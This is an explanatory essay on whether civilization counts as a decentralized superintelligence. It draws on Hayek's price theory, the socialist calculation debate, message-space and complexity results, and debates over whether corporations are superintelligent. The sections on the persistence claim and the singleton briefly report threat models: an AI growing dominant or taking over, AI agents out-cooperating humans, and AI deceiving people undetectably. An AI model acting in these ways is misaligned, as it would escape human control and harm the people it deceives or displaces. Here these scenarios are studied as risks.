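# Civilization as a decentralized superintelligence: the argument from voluntary cooperation, and whether it survives superhuman agents

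## What does it mean to call civilization a superintelligence?

Some economists and computer scientists hold that human civilization is already a superintelligence. The word normally refers to a future machine that far exceeds the best human minds across nearly all kinds of problem. These writers apply it to the existing network of people, firms and institutions that grows food, designs computer chips and runs hospitals with nobody in overall charge. The members of that network trade and cooperate by choice, and together they solve problems that none of them could solve alone. The writers conclude that AI systems should join the network as new participants, and that nobody should build a single system to replace it.

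The fullest statement of this idea is in *Gaming the future* (Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, 2022). Its chapter on AI, which the Foresight Institute published online as *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, describes civilization as "already a superintelligence that is aligned with human interests". On this account, civilization is superintelligent because it organizes its members' intelligence into greater problem-solving ability, and aligned because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation, which tends to leave each participant better off by their own standards. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson ask why we should replace it with one all-powerful machine when the same effort could go into making room in it for AI.

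### The vocabulary

The all-powerful machine is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Foresight raises concerns about one variety, the AGI singleton. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as a person at most intellectual work. An AGI singleton would dominate the world and replace civilization as the place where the important thinking happens.

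Bostrom defines a singleton broadly enough that a single moral code could count as one if it spread everywhere and enforced itself, with its followers favouring one another. Defenders of voluntary cooperation want something similar, a norm against force that everyone expects everyone else to uphold. Their order is probably not a singleton, since Bostrom also requires the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, and a norm against force leaves each party free to choose its own goals. But the two are closer than the terms "civilization" and "singleton" suggest. A singleton could stay almost invisible, guarantee security and a few other background conditions, and leave its inhabitants to trade as they liked.

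A multipolar world, by contrast, has several independent powers, none of which can overrule the rest. Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, thinks this keeps dealings voluntary, because a single dominant actor can break the rules without fearing a response. She sees decentralization as a matter of degree. Natural language is her extreme case, since speakers keep renegotiating what words mean and no authority decides for them. Markets are in the middle, because managers give orders within corporations but nobody runs the market as a whole. Governments are more centralized still. She also thinks a multipolar order can correct itself. For example, the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, made France and Sweden guarantors of the constitution of the Holy Roman Empire, so that anyone injured under the treaty could call on them.

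Voluntary exchange is an interaction that each party is free to refuse. Foresight Institute's *2. OVERVIEW* defines an action as voluntary if it depends only on the player's own internal logic. This standard is weak enough that someone who takes a terrible job to avoid hunger still counts as exchanging voluntarily.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

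If civilization is any of these, it is the collective kind. But Bostrom's definition rules it out. According to EA Forum's *collective superintelligence*, the system's performance across many very general domains must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system. Present-day civilization is itself a current cognitive system, so it cannot meet this standard. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson use a lower standard, comparing civilization with its members. This is reasonable, and close to what people mean when they call a machine superintelligent because it beats every human. But meeting the lower standard is no evidence that civilization would outperform a new kind of system built outside it.

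### What "aligned" means without a goal

The argument does not require civilization to be conscious, and its proponents do not suggest that it is. In a book passage excerpted on organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, Bostrom likewise contrasts a loosely integrated collective superintelligence with the more fanciful notion that the internet might "wake up" as a unified mind.

Civilization also has no will, in the sense of a single point where it makes decisions. Foresight compares it to a computer running seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). The kernel applies a few fixed rules about which programs may make requests of which others, and all the specialized knowledge is in the programs. Foresight describes civilization similarly, as entities making requests of other entities under institutions that never have to settle what everyone should want.

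Civilization therefore has no single goal either. A utility function is a single scale that ranks every outcome and that an agent acts to maximize. According to the Foresight Institute chapter, civilization has no utility function, only a tropism, a direction in which it tends to grow. The chapter takes the view that civilization's intelligence and safety both depend on the lack of a utility function, because a negotiated compromise among people with very different ends holds civilization together.

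"Aligned" has an unusual meaning here. In AI research it usually describes an agent whose aims match those of the people it affects. The chapter quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who describes the problem as building superintelligences that *want* good outcomes. Civilization has no wants, so it can be aligned only in the way a decent legal system is, through what it allows people to do to one another. The chapter's model is the U.S. Constitution, which gave each official the least power the job required and set institutions against each other. The chapter presents the Constitution as a design for avoiding tyranny, not for serving everyone's interests perfectly, and makes the same modest claim for civilization. An observer can therefore judge civilization's alignment only by what happens to the people inside it.

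### Where the argument comes from

The argument starts from "The Use of Knowledge in Society", a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek about facts, skills and preferences that many people hold in pieces and no one holds as a whole. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he described the extended order, his name for the network of cooperation among strangers that grows from property, contract and trade without anyone designing it. The same year, Miller and K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, published their papers on agoric systems, software whose parts own, price and trade computing resources and services. Miller later told an interviewer that they had begun this work in 1983. Miller (2018) named the claim in a talk on 2 May, *Civilization as relevant superintelligence*. According to the podcast notes, he argued that people may not know how to align AGI but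 do have experience of aligning organizations. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that the AI systems already in use should change how people expect superintelligence to arrive. His 2019 report of the same title set out comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model in which general capability comes from many task-bounded services and needs no single agent with long-term goals. *Gaming the Future* followed in 2022. Duettmann (2024) began publishing an updated and much simplified version on LessWrong, with chapters appearing into January 2025, and credited the key ideas about a future that benefits people without harming others to Miller, working with Drexler.

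### The argument in steps

The pieces fit together roughly like this.

1. Knowledge, skills and goals lie scattered across many people, each of whom plans mostly in ignorance of everyone else's plans.
2. Property, contracts and prices let people act on what others know without having to learn it; a price, for instance, sums up what buyers would give for a thing and what it costs sellers to provide.
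3. The network as a whole therefore solves more problems than any single member, or any system that someone might design to do its job. This is the capability claim.
4. People who are free to refuse tend to accept only what they expect to benefit them.
5. Over history, people have gained more and more freedom to refuse, and most of them do better by keeping that norm than by breaking it.
6. The network therefore increasingly serves its members by their own standards. This is the alignment claim.
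7. AI systems can take part under the same norm, whatever kind of minds they have, and as long as each is small beside all the others, each has reason to uphold it.
8. The network will therefore go on outperforming its parts and go on serving its members after superhuman AI agents have joined. This is the persistence claim.
9. A singleton would be a worse bet. Rivals who expect a takeover have reason to strike first, even if the takeover is technically impossible and they merely believe in it. If the singleton did arrive, everyone's future would hang on whether its goals suited them.
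10. People should therefore bring AI into the network and avoid building a singleton.

The idea in step 5 that a norm can hold because most people gain from it comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A Schelling point is a solution people converge on without talking, because each expects the others to find it obvious. Armies settle on a river as the border for this reason. Duettmann thinks voluntarism is becoming a Schelling point for civilization, because although a player might occasionally gain by force, using it would weaken the norms and free everyone else to use force too.

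Capability does not imply alignment. Bostrom notes, in another passage collected by organism.earth, that a society with greater collective intelligence need not be better off, or even wiser. An economy can become extremely good at solving problems while solving only those of a small number of its members. Evidence that markets solve problems well therefore does not show that they serve people's interests broadly.

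### What would prove each claim wrong

Civilization plainly outperforms any one person, since no individual could feed a city or build a modern computer from raw materials. The contested claim is that it also outperforms anything someone could design in its place. A single system would refute this if, by gathering and using knowledge that is now scattered, it matched civilization over a broad range of problems without getting most of its competence from civilization. Success in a few domains would not be enough, so a chess program that beats every human committee does not refute the claim. Miller and Drexler proposed a thought experiment for making such comparisons, in which one puts a person or a whole ecosystem in a box and passes in problems and rewards through a window.

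The claim could also fail if exchange isn't what makes civilization good at solving problems. Much of civilization's problem-solving happens inside organizations where people follow instructions, and Duettmann herself calls corporations the dominant entities in markets. If groups with a boss did as well as groups that trade, on the same problems and with the same resources, civilization would be no less intelligent, but the case for building AI on the model of a market would be much weaker.

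Evidence that people who were free to refuse regularly ended up worse off would undermine the alignment claim. They might misjudge what they are agreeing to or have no decent alternative. Two parties can also agree on a deal that harms a third who had no chance to decline it. Such a deal fails the proponents' own standard of a Pareto-preferred change, which makes someone better off and no one worse off. The Foresight Institute overview calls the link between consent and benefit a "rule of thumb", which seems an accurate description.

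The historical premise can also be tested. Duettmann relies on the absence of war between major powers and a long decline in violent death, first relative to population and more recently in absolute numbers. She grants that the decline has been imperfect, especially recently. If strong states caused the decline, it would be poor support for decentralization, even if all the figures are correct.

The book's Foresight Institute chapter also contains an awkward case. It attributes the atrocities humans commit against animals to the lack of any voluntary framework between species. That may well be right, but it means a civilization can grow steadily more capable, and more consensual among its members, while its treatment of creatures that cannot accept or decline an offer remains appalling.

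The persistence claim matters most for AI policy, and it depends heavily on its conditions. The chapter on AI begins by supposing that computer security is a solved problem. It then argues that nobody need worry about the goals of future AI systems as long as those systems can pursue them only through voluntary cooperation, since a drive to acquire resources is harmless in an agent that has to buy them. The chapter also says the norm could collapse if one entity grew "sufficiently large that the rest of the world is not much bigger".

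Several kinds of finding would therefore count against it. The most direct would be good reason to expect a single AI system to reach that size. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton of some sort, and the Foresight Institute overview accepts that no law guarantees the spontaneous order will win out over a winner-takes-all race. A second would be evidence that strong agents do better by taking than by trading, even when none of them dominates. A third would be evidence that people lose out even if the rules survive. The overview describes two ways this could happen. AI agents that can inspect each other's source code might make binding commitments that humans cannot match, and so "out-cooperate" them. Agents might also deceive people in ways that no one can detect. The overview's counterargument is comparative advantage, the principle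 that a party who is worse at everything can still gain from trade by specializing. But it says this helps humans on the condition that human complexity contributes at all to what the AIs want.

Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), an early blog reply, called the book very optimistic about AIs being cooperative. That looks fair as a criticism of the view that a balanced world will come about. The proponents have a stronger case that a world with secure computers and no dominant player would be a good one for AI to enter. Even then, they ask only that the balance last until later and cleverer participants can find new ways to keep it.

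## How can exchange use knowledge that no participant has?

The capability claim depends on the idea that people who trade can act on facts that only strangers know. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) explains how.

Hayek argued that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if a single mind knew what everyone wanted and what resources existed, but no mind does. He conceded that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was thinking of everyday facts, such as an idle machine, an unused skill, or a surplus in a warehouse. His examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. A central office cannot easily collect such facts as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters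 for the decision.

People could not report some of this knowledge even if they wanted to. Hayek argued in *The Fatal Conceit* that much of what a person knows comes to mind only while he works on a particular task with the materials in front of him. So decisions have to stay with the people on the spot. Those people also have to fit their plans into everyone else's, but Hayek argued that they need to know very little about the rest of the world to do that.

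### A shortage of tin

Hayek illustrated this with tin, and made-up numbers show how his example works. Suppose three firms buy tin. Each can use a limited amount and knows what a ton is worth to its own business.

| Firm | Tons it can use | Value of a ton to the firm | Tons bought when supply is 90 (price $4) | Tons bought when supply is 60 (price $6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $9 | 40 | 40 |
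| B | 30 | $6 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 30 | $4 | 20 | 0 |

At $4 a ton, A and B buy all they can use. C takes the remaining 20 tons, which are worth exactly $4 each to it. Then a mine floods and supply drops to 60 tons. A and B together want 70, so they bid the price above $4, and C drops out at once. A and B still want 70 tons at every price between $4 and $6. At $6, B gains nothing from an extra ton and settles for 20, so the bidding stops.

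This is the most valuable use of 60 tons, worth $480 to the firms (40 tons at $9 plus 20 tons at $6). If an official who knew only that tin had become a third scarcer had cut every firm's purchases by a third, the tin would have been worth about $413 to them. To do better, the official would need to know what tin was worth to each firm, whereas in the market each firm needs to know only what tin is worth to itself and the price.

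None of the three firms has to know about the flood. If the mine had stayed open and a fourth firm had been willing to pay $10 a ton for 30 tons, the price would also have settled at $6, and A, B and C would have done the same things. Hayek thought it very significant that the cause makes no difference. The adjustment also spreads. B is ten tons short and looks for a substitute, which raises the substitute's price, and the people who use that substitute economize in turn. In *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek described prices as signals that travel along chains of people, each of whom combines several signals and passes on the result.

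The $480 reflects only what firms are able and willing to pay. If C were a poor clinic and A made Christmas decorations, the tin would still go to A. Hayek granted in a 1968 lecture, which Marcellus Snow later translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, that a market does not in general satisfy the ends most people think important before the less important ones.

The table is also artificial because it lists the values 9, 6 and 4 as if they were already known. B may discover that it can manage on 20 tons only because its engineers look for savings when the price is $6. In the lecture Hayek defined competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. He compared it to a race, which nobody would hold if they knew the winner in advance. He argued that, as a result, where competition is useful, no observer has the full list of facts needed to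 check how well it worked. At most, one can check whether societies that rely on competition discover more than others do. Hayek thought the history of civilization emphatically confirmed that they do. He may be right, but the lecture offers no data for this claim.

### The calculation debate

Hayek developed these ideas during a long dispute about whether a socialist state could plan an economy rationally. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that it could not. He imagined a state that owned all the means of production and gave its citizens coupons for consumer goods. Citizens could still swap these goods, and if they exchanged one cigar for five cigarettes, officials could adopt that rate. But nobody would buy or sell blast furnaces or coal seams, so these would have no prices. A state considering a new railway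 could list the labour, iron and coal the railway would use and the haulage it would save, but would have no common unit for comparing them.

Some socialists proposed comparing goods by the hours of labour they take to make. Mises answered with an example in which two goods each take ten hours in all. The first takes eight hours of work plus two units of a raw material, each unit of which takes an hour to produce. The second takes nine hours and one unit of the material. The goods are equal when counted in hours, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

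Mises accepted that an unchanging economy could do without calculation, because it could keep repeating whatever had worked before. Hayek likewise held that economic problems arise only because of change.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a socialist state could copy the market. Jacek Kochanowicz summarizes the scheme from Lange's *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Consumers buy freely, and a Central Planning Board sets the prices of inputs. The managers of state firms choose the cheapest method of production and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals its price. The Board raises the price of inputs that run short and lowers the price of those that pile up. Lange credited Mises with making socialists take the problem seriously.

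Lange's method works on the tin example. The Board posts $4, receives orders for at least 70 tons against a supply of 60, raises the price, and reaches $6 without learning what tin is worth to anyone. It works because Lange borrowed the mechanism that Hayek was describing. By then both men agreed that prices reduce how much each participant needs to know, but they disagreed about whether this required private owners.

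Hayek's *Socialist Calculation* (1940) dismisses two older proposals, calculating in physical units and having planners work out all the values themselves. It then considers competition under state ownership, as Lange proposed. Under that scheme, a board can only post prices for classes of goods and revise them from time to time. This works best for goods like tin, where one ton is much like another. A buyer and a seller, by contrast, can agree on a price for one machine, built to order and delivered next week.

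Hayek had already raised a different objection in a 1935 essay, reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*. When a manager promises to earn more from a plant than its present user does, somebody has to decide whether to hand it over on the strength of that promise. A state board can look only at the manager's record, and it cannot tell whether past losses came from foolish decisions or from sensible risks that went wrong. A manager who can lose his position but cannot keep the profits will avoid risk. Hayek concluded that the official who approved the decision would be the one really responsible for it, and that nobody could say whose mistake a failure was. He could see no way around these obstacles, but he did not claim that competitive socialism was impossible.

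The objection about risk has held up better than the one about slow and crude prices. Faster computers let a board revise more prices more often, but the board must still judge whose forecasts deserve backing. The problem of risk also arises under capitalism. Shareholders entrust capital to managers who do not own most of it, and large firms, as Ronald Coase stressed, allocate resources internally by instruction. Mises thought that company directors behaved differently from officials because they held shares or hoped to, but a state could in principle try to copy some of these incentives.

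Soviet history is better evidence about command planning than about Lange's proposal, because Soviet planners mostly issued output targets and did not adjust prices by trial and error as he proposed. In his foreword to Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev writes that the Soviet government set 22 million prices and 460,000 wage rates, and that by official count 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from state shops. The foreword is a polemic, but nobody seriously disputes the shortages. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, observe that the Soviet collapse discredited central planning for a generation, but that the hope of achieving socialism's goals survived.

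### How small can the messages be?

Hayek claimed that the price system economizes on knowledge, but he did not measure how much. From 1960 the economist Leonid Hurwicz developed a way to measure it. Suppose a list of numbers is posted on a public board. Each trader checks the list against his own tastes and holdings, which nobody else can see, and accepts it or objects. If nobody objects, the trades on the list go ahead. The dimension of the message space is how many independent numbers the list must contain.

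For a competitive market with *n* traders and *l* goods the count is simple. One good serves as money, so the list needs *l* − 1 prices. It also needs each trader's purchases or sales of the *l* − 1 other goods, since his budget then fixes his money. What some people buy others must sell, so the last trader's row follows from the rest. The total is

(*l* − 1) + (*n* − 1)(*l* − 1) = *n*(*l* − 1).

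When one seller trades two goods, tin and money, with firms A, B and C, four numbers describe the exchange, one price and three purchases. A thousand traders and a hundred goods need 99,000 numbers, though each trader reads only the 99 prices and his own trades.

Hurwicz proved that no process of this kind can use fewer numbers if it must always reach an efficient outcome, one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter reached the same result in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (1974). In *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely* (1982), James Jordan showed that the competitive process is essentially the only one that achieves this minimum while leaving no trader worse off than if he had not traded. That condition is a version of the freedom to refuse, so the theorem connects voluntary exchange with the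 small amount of information that prices require.

The proof starts by supposing that traders in two different economies accept the same list. If one trader in the first economy is replaced by his counterpart from the second, everyone still accepts the list, because each trader checks it against his own tastes alone. So the same trades must be efficient in the mixed economy. Efficiency requires that all traders value an extra unit of each good, relative to money, at the same rate, so the newcomer must value the goods at the same rate as the trader he replaced. In a family of economies simple enough for that rate to reveal a trader's tastes completely, the two traders must be identical. The same argument applies to every trader, so the two economies must be identical, and every economy in the family needs its own list. In the usual family, each trader spends a fixed share of his wealth on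 each good. Describing one trader takes *l* − 1 numbers, so describing the whole economy takes *n*(*l* − 1).

In that simple family, with everyone's holdings fixed, prices don't reduce the amount of communication, since the traders could report their tastes in full with just as many numbers. Prices do reduce it when tastes are complicated, because a full report might then run to any length while the competitive list stays the same size. The theorem also assumes that traders can divide goods finely and like mixtures at least as much as extremes, and it rules out tricks such as encoding two numbers in the digits of one.

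When goods cannot be divided, there may be no prices for the individual goods that lead to the best outcome. Suppose a government is selling two radio licences. A phone company would pay $10 million for the pair and nothing for one alone. A taxi firm needs only one and would pay $6 million for either. The phone company should get both. But to keep the taxi firm from buying, each licence must cost at least $6 million, and the phone company will not pay $12 million for the pair. The seller can fix this by setting a price for the pair as well as for a single licence, such as $8 million for the pair and $7 million for one.

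Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal studied the limits of this remedy in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* (2006). They proved that any method guaranteed to find the best allocation must also, in effect, reveal prices that would support it. For two buyers with arbitrary tastes and *L* items, that means a price for each of the 2^*L* − 1 bundles. Twenty licences make 1,048,575 bundles, and each extra licence roughly doubles the number. Even guaranteeing a better result than selling everything as one lot takes an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. The difficulty comes mainly from items that are worth more together than separately. When items are substitutes in a suitable sense, one price per item is enough.

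This lower bound applies to planning boards as well as to auctions, so it is not an argument for planning. It does limit what defenders of exchange can claim, because much of an economy consists of things that are worth little without each other, such as the two halves of a bridge, and prices alone do not determine how to combine them.

### Finding the prices

These theorems give the number of entries in a correct list, but they do not explain how anyone arrives at that list. The obvious procedure, which Lange gave his Board, is to raise the price of whatever is short and lower the price of whatever is in surplus. This works for tin, but not always. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf constructed an economy with only three goods in which prices adjusted by this rule circle the equilibrium forever.

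There may be no fast general procedure for computing equilibrium prices. *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (Xi Chen, Decheng Dai, Ye Du and Shang-Hua Teng, 2009) showed that the problem is PPAD-complete even when traders have quite simple tastes. Every problem in the class PPAD has a solution, but the known general methods may take an enormous number of steps to find it. Most computer scientists who work on PPAD-complete problems expect them to be hard, though nobody has proved it. Equilibrium prices are easy to compute in some markets, such as those where an extra unit of a good is always worth the same to a given trader.

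This result is a problem both for a central planner who hopes to compute the right prices and for the idea that markets reach equilibrium, since a market is itself made of people and machines doing computations. The computer scientist Kamal Jain said, roughly, that if your laptop can't find the equilibrium, neither can the market.

Robert Axtell responded in *The Complexity of Exchange* (2005) by dropping the requirement that trade happen at equilibrium prices. In his model, people meet in pairs or small groups and trade only when all of them gain, so the process can't cycle and settles down. The computation needed grows only polynomially with the number of traders and goods, which makes it feasible for a large economy. However, different people pay different amounts for the same good, and final wealth depends on who met whom.

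In the tin market, for example, suppose the seller has not yet noticed the shortage. He sells 20 tons to C and 30 to B at the old price of $4, which leaves 10 for A. A still wants 30 more tons, each worth $9 to it. It buys C's 20 tons at $7 and then 10 from B at some price between $6 and $9. The tin ends up where it did before, with 40 tons at A and 20 at B, but C has made $60 by buying early, at A's expense. In a richer model, where wealth affects what people want, such accidents would also change the final use of the goods.

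Axtell's market is probably closer to the one Hayek had in mind than an equilibrium model is. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek preferred the word "order" to "equilibrium" because order can exist in degrees, whereas a true equilibrium would require all the facts to have been discovered already. This makes his position easier to defend but also weaker. Decentralized trade is feasible where computing an equilibrium may not be, but it lacks an equilibrium's guarantees. A planner willing to accept a merely good plan could avoid the hardness results in the same way.

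### What prices leave out

Firms A, B and C each know what tin is worth to them, and the market works without anyone else finding out. But traders sometimes also need to know something about the tin itself, or about next year. Suppose an investor pays inspectors, learns that another mine will soon close, and buys tin today. The purchase raises the price, which leads other people to economize on tin before the shortage arrives.

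Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed why a price cannot spread all of this knowledge in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If the price revealed everything the inspectors had found, everyone else could learn it from the price for free, and nobody would pay for inspections. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and sending inspectors would become profitable again. The market is stable only between these extremes, where random changes in supply partly hide what informed traders know, and those traders earn just enough to cover the cost of finding out. This is consistent with Hayek's account of estate agents and arbitrageurs, who make a living from what others have not yet noticed, but it rules out a stronger reading of his argument, on which a price sums up everything that anyone knows.

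A price can also be wrong because it sums up mistaken beliefs. American house prices before 2007 coordinated millions of builders, buyers and lenders, but badly. Lange thought markets gave proper signals for short-term production but not for long-term investment, and he counted this as an advantage of planning. Hayek had already argued in the 1935 essay that central planning would inevitably make even more serious mistakes of the kind that lead to crises, though he allowed that it could share the losses more evenly. Neither had a way to predict the future, and the case for decentralized investment depends on letting many people back different guesses with their own money.

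Other things never enter the price. Mises himself pointed out that someone calculating the profit from a waterworks cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except by estimating the loss of tourists. He thought people could weigh such things directly, but that is harder when the person who profits from the waterworks is not the one who loved the waterfall. Ulrich Witt makes a related objection to Hayek in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013). Competition brings new products and lower costs quickly, but nobody can predict the consequences of innovation, so fast discovery does not by itself prove a benefit to the common good.

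Hayek would have said that this judges the market by the wrong standard. He wanted to compare it with the other methods people actually have, and he thought it compared very well. He and the message-space theorists established that people with separate knowledge can coordinate through prices while telling each other very little. This makes a strong case against any planning office that has to wait for reports from below. Hayek granted, however, that an economy would produce more if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were available in one place and could be entered into a computer. That concession was safe in 1968, but how much it weakens his argument now depends on whether AI systems could gather such knowledge themselves.

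## Do corporations, markets and civilizations already count as superintelligences?

Prices let people use knowledge they don't have, so a network of traders can do things that none of its members could do alone. Calling the network itself intelligent is a further step, which Miller and Drexler took in 1988 with a thought experiment and a claim about human society.

### The box test

In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Miller and Drexler imagine a box with a window for passing in problems and rewards. A box of algae and fish solves a few problems, such as turning light into chemical energy, and mostly ignores the reward. A box with an intelligent person solves a broader range. A box holding an industrial civilization, including algae, fish and Bell Labs, solves vastly more. Miller and Drexler propose the ability to solve problems set from outside as a measure of intelligence.

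A companion paper, *Markets and Computation* (1988), defends the measure against the objection that intelligence means achieving one's own goals, and a society has none. People who take intelligence tests don't choose the questions either, so Miller and Drexler would judge a society by the range of goals it can achieve, its speed, and how efficiently it uses its resources. They apply the same measure to corporations, to temporary groups of suppliers and subcontractors, and to the markets that bring those groups together.

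Civilization beats each of its members on this test almost automatically, because its box contains all of them. If someone passes in a chess problem, the civilization can hand it to its best player. So the test shows that organization adds something only on problems that no member could solve. Miller and Drexler's example is the computer industry, whose accomplishments no individual could equal. The example is convincing as far as it goes, but a civilization's box is enormously larger than a person's. Measuring efficiency is supposed to correct for this, but Miller and Drexler give no way to compare the resources of one person with those of billions.

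They conclude that human society is arguably the most intelligent system known, though they expect many readers to find this absurd. To the objection that society is poorly structured and slow to reform, they reply that brains are presumably badly structured too, and change far more slowly. To those who cite committees, crowds and electorates, they reply that humans have intestines as well as brains, and nobody judges a person's intelligence by the intestines. They grant that individuals can do things that groups can't, but compare this objection to calling Newton stupid for not speaking Urdu. They blame the failures of governments and bureaucracies on a few individuals trying to direct everyone else.

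The reply about structure seems right. The one about intestines is weaker, because committees and electorates make the decisions that a society has to make as a whole, such as whether to go to war. The reply about bureaucracy would also apply to large companies, which consist of a few people directing many and make up much of the computer industry that Miller and Drexler admire. Whether the Newton reply works depends on whether the things groups can't do are incidental to intelligence, like Urdu, or central to it.

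### Others who say yes

The economist Robin Hanson also thinks, in *How Group Minds Differ* (Overcoming Bias), that we already have superintelligences in the form of group minds. Other writers agree but draw very different lessons.

Some writers who compare corporations to AI mean it as a warning. The computer designer W. Daniel Hillis argued in *The First Machine Intelligences* (2019) that corporations and nation states are hybrid superintelligences, made of people and information technology, whose emergent goals don't always match the interests of their creators. The novelist Charles Stross, in a 2017 talk, called corporations "slow AI" and compared their pursuit of revenue to a machine turning everything into paperclips. Kuipers (2012), by contrast, thinks the risk of a robot takeover is very small. He regards corporations as artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent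 agents, and wants people to work out what rights and responsibilities corporations should have.

These arguments are awkward for Duettmann, Miller and Peterson because they start from the same premise, that superintelligence already exists, but conclude that it is not reliably aligned. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists a question that bears on both sides: whether the methods people use to control institutions keep working as the institutions become more intelligent. Nobody seems to have a good answer.

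Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, makes a more modest claim in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He says that intelligence is in the eye of the beholder and that people can adopt or drop a definition according to its usefulness. He groups the three systems together because each reduces reality to narrow inputs (bits, entries on forms, prices) and finds patterns in them faster and in larger quantities than a human mind could. He thinks the comparison has practical uses. He would supervise learning machines much as an agency supervises a junior official, with training and certification followed by continued checks through probation, audits and promotion or removal. He also warns that controls on markets and bureaucracies developed over centuries, and that there will be much less time to develop controls on machines.

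The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AI to markets to make it seem less exotic. AI researchers jokingly picture language models as shoggoths, shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) applies the image to the market system, a vast, shapeless whole formed from countless local markets. That system handles complexity that personal ties never could. Without it, people might have been unable to work with someone from a village twenty miles away. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which the two wrote with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, describes large models as a new system of the same kind, one that reorganizes information so that people can coordinate on a large scale. Farrell and Shalizi are dismissive of the idea that a machine will suddenly develop superhuman intelligence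 and its own goals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* calls it a scandal that this dream of the 1990s still shapes debate.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, does use the word "superintelligence". According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he told an audience at Harvard in November 2025 that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures have capabilities that individual humans lack. Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Already Here and Its Social* (2025) adds markets to the list. Weyl's example is Kaizen, the Japanese practice of giving factory workers selected information about the wider production process so that they can improve their own step. He defines an intelligent system as one that monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by an internal logic.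 He compares this to the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their environment regulate themselves as a single system.

By that standard a healthy forest may well be intelligent, and Weyl might accept that. But self-regulation is little evidence of how hard a problem a system can solve. Even if Danzig, Farrell, Shalizi and Weyl are all right, it doesn't follow that civilization would outperform a machine built to replace it. Miller and Drexler's measure is the relevant one for that claim about capability.

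### The case against

Yudkowsky rejects the comparison. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, the reference site for which he wrote most of the AI material, gives the reasons in detail. If a corporation the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have found its strongest player and perhaps done slightly better than that player alone, but it would have lost to the world champion. Boeing, however, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because aircraft design splits into parts that thousands of people can work on at once, while choosing a move in Go mostly doesn't.

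Arbital adds that corporations think no faster than their employees, can't improve their employees' brains, and often pursue strategies that a human observer can see are worse than the alternatives. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* reaches a similar conclusion using Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective form, but no number of people could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded.

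Scott Alexander took the same side in a 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Things That Are Not Superintelligences*. His 2018 post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* was a reply to an essay in which the science fiction writer Ted Chiang had argued that the real danger was runaway capitalism. Alexander agreed that corporations and future superintelligences are both non-human optimizers, which push relentlessly towards one result while ignoring much of what people value. But optimizers can differ hugely in how well they optimize, as evolution and a chess program do.

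The Einstein example is less decisive than it looks, because it is a thought experiment and Einstein himself had help. He learned much of the geometry he needed from his friend Marcel Grossmann. Groups have also done deep intellectual work. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone interested to help find a new proof of a difficult theorem in combinatorics. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments and found one. But some of them were among the best mathematicians in the world, so the project shows that strong minds can work together on a hard problem, not that many ordinary minds can add up to a strong one.

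### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Microsoft hosted a chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and anyone on the internet who wanted to play. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had 24 hours per move, and Kasparov's opponents chose their moves by vote. Four strong young players suggested moves, and one of them, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, worked closely with the people analysing the game on a public bulletin board. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

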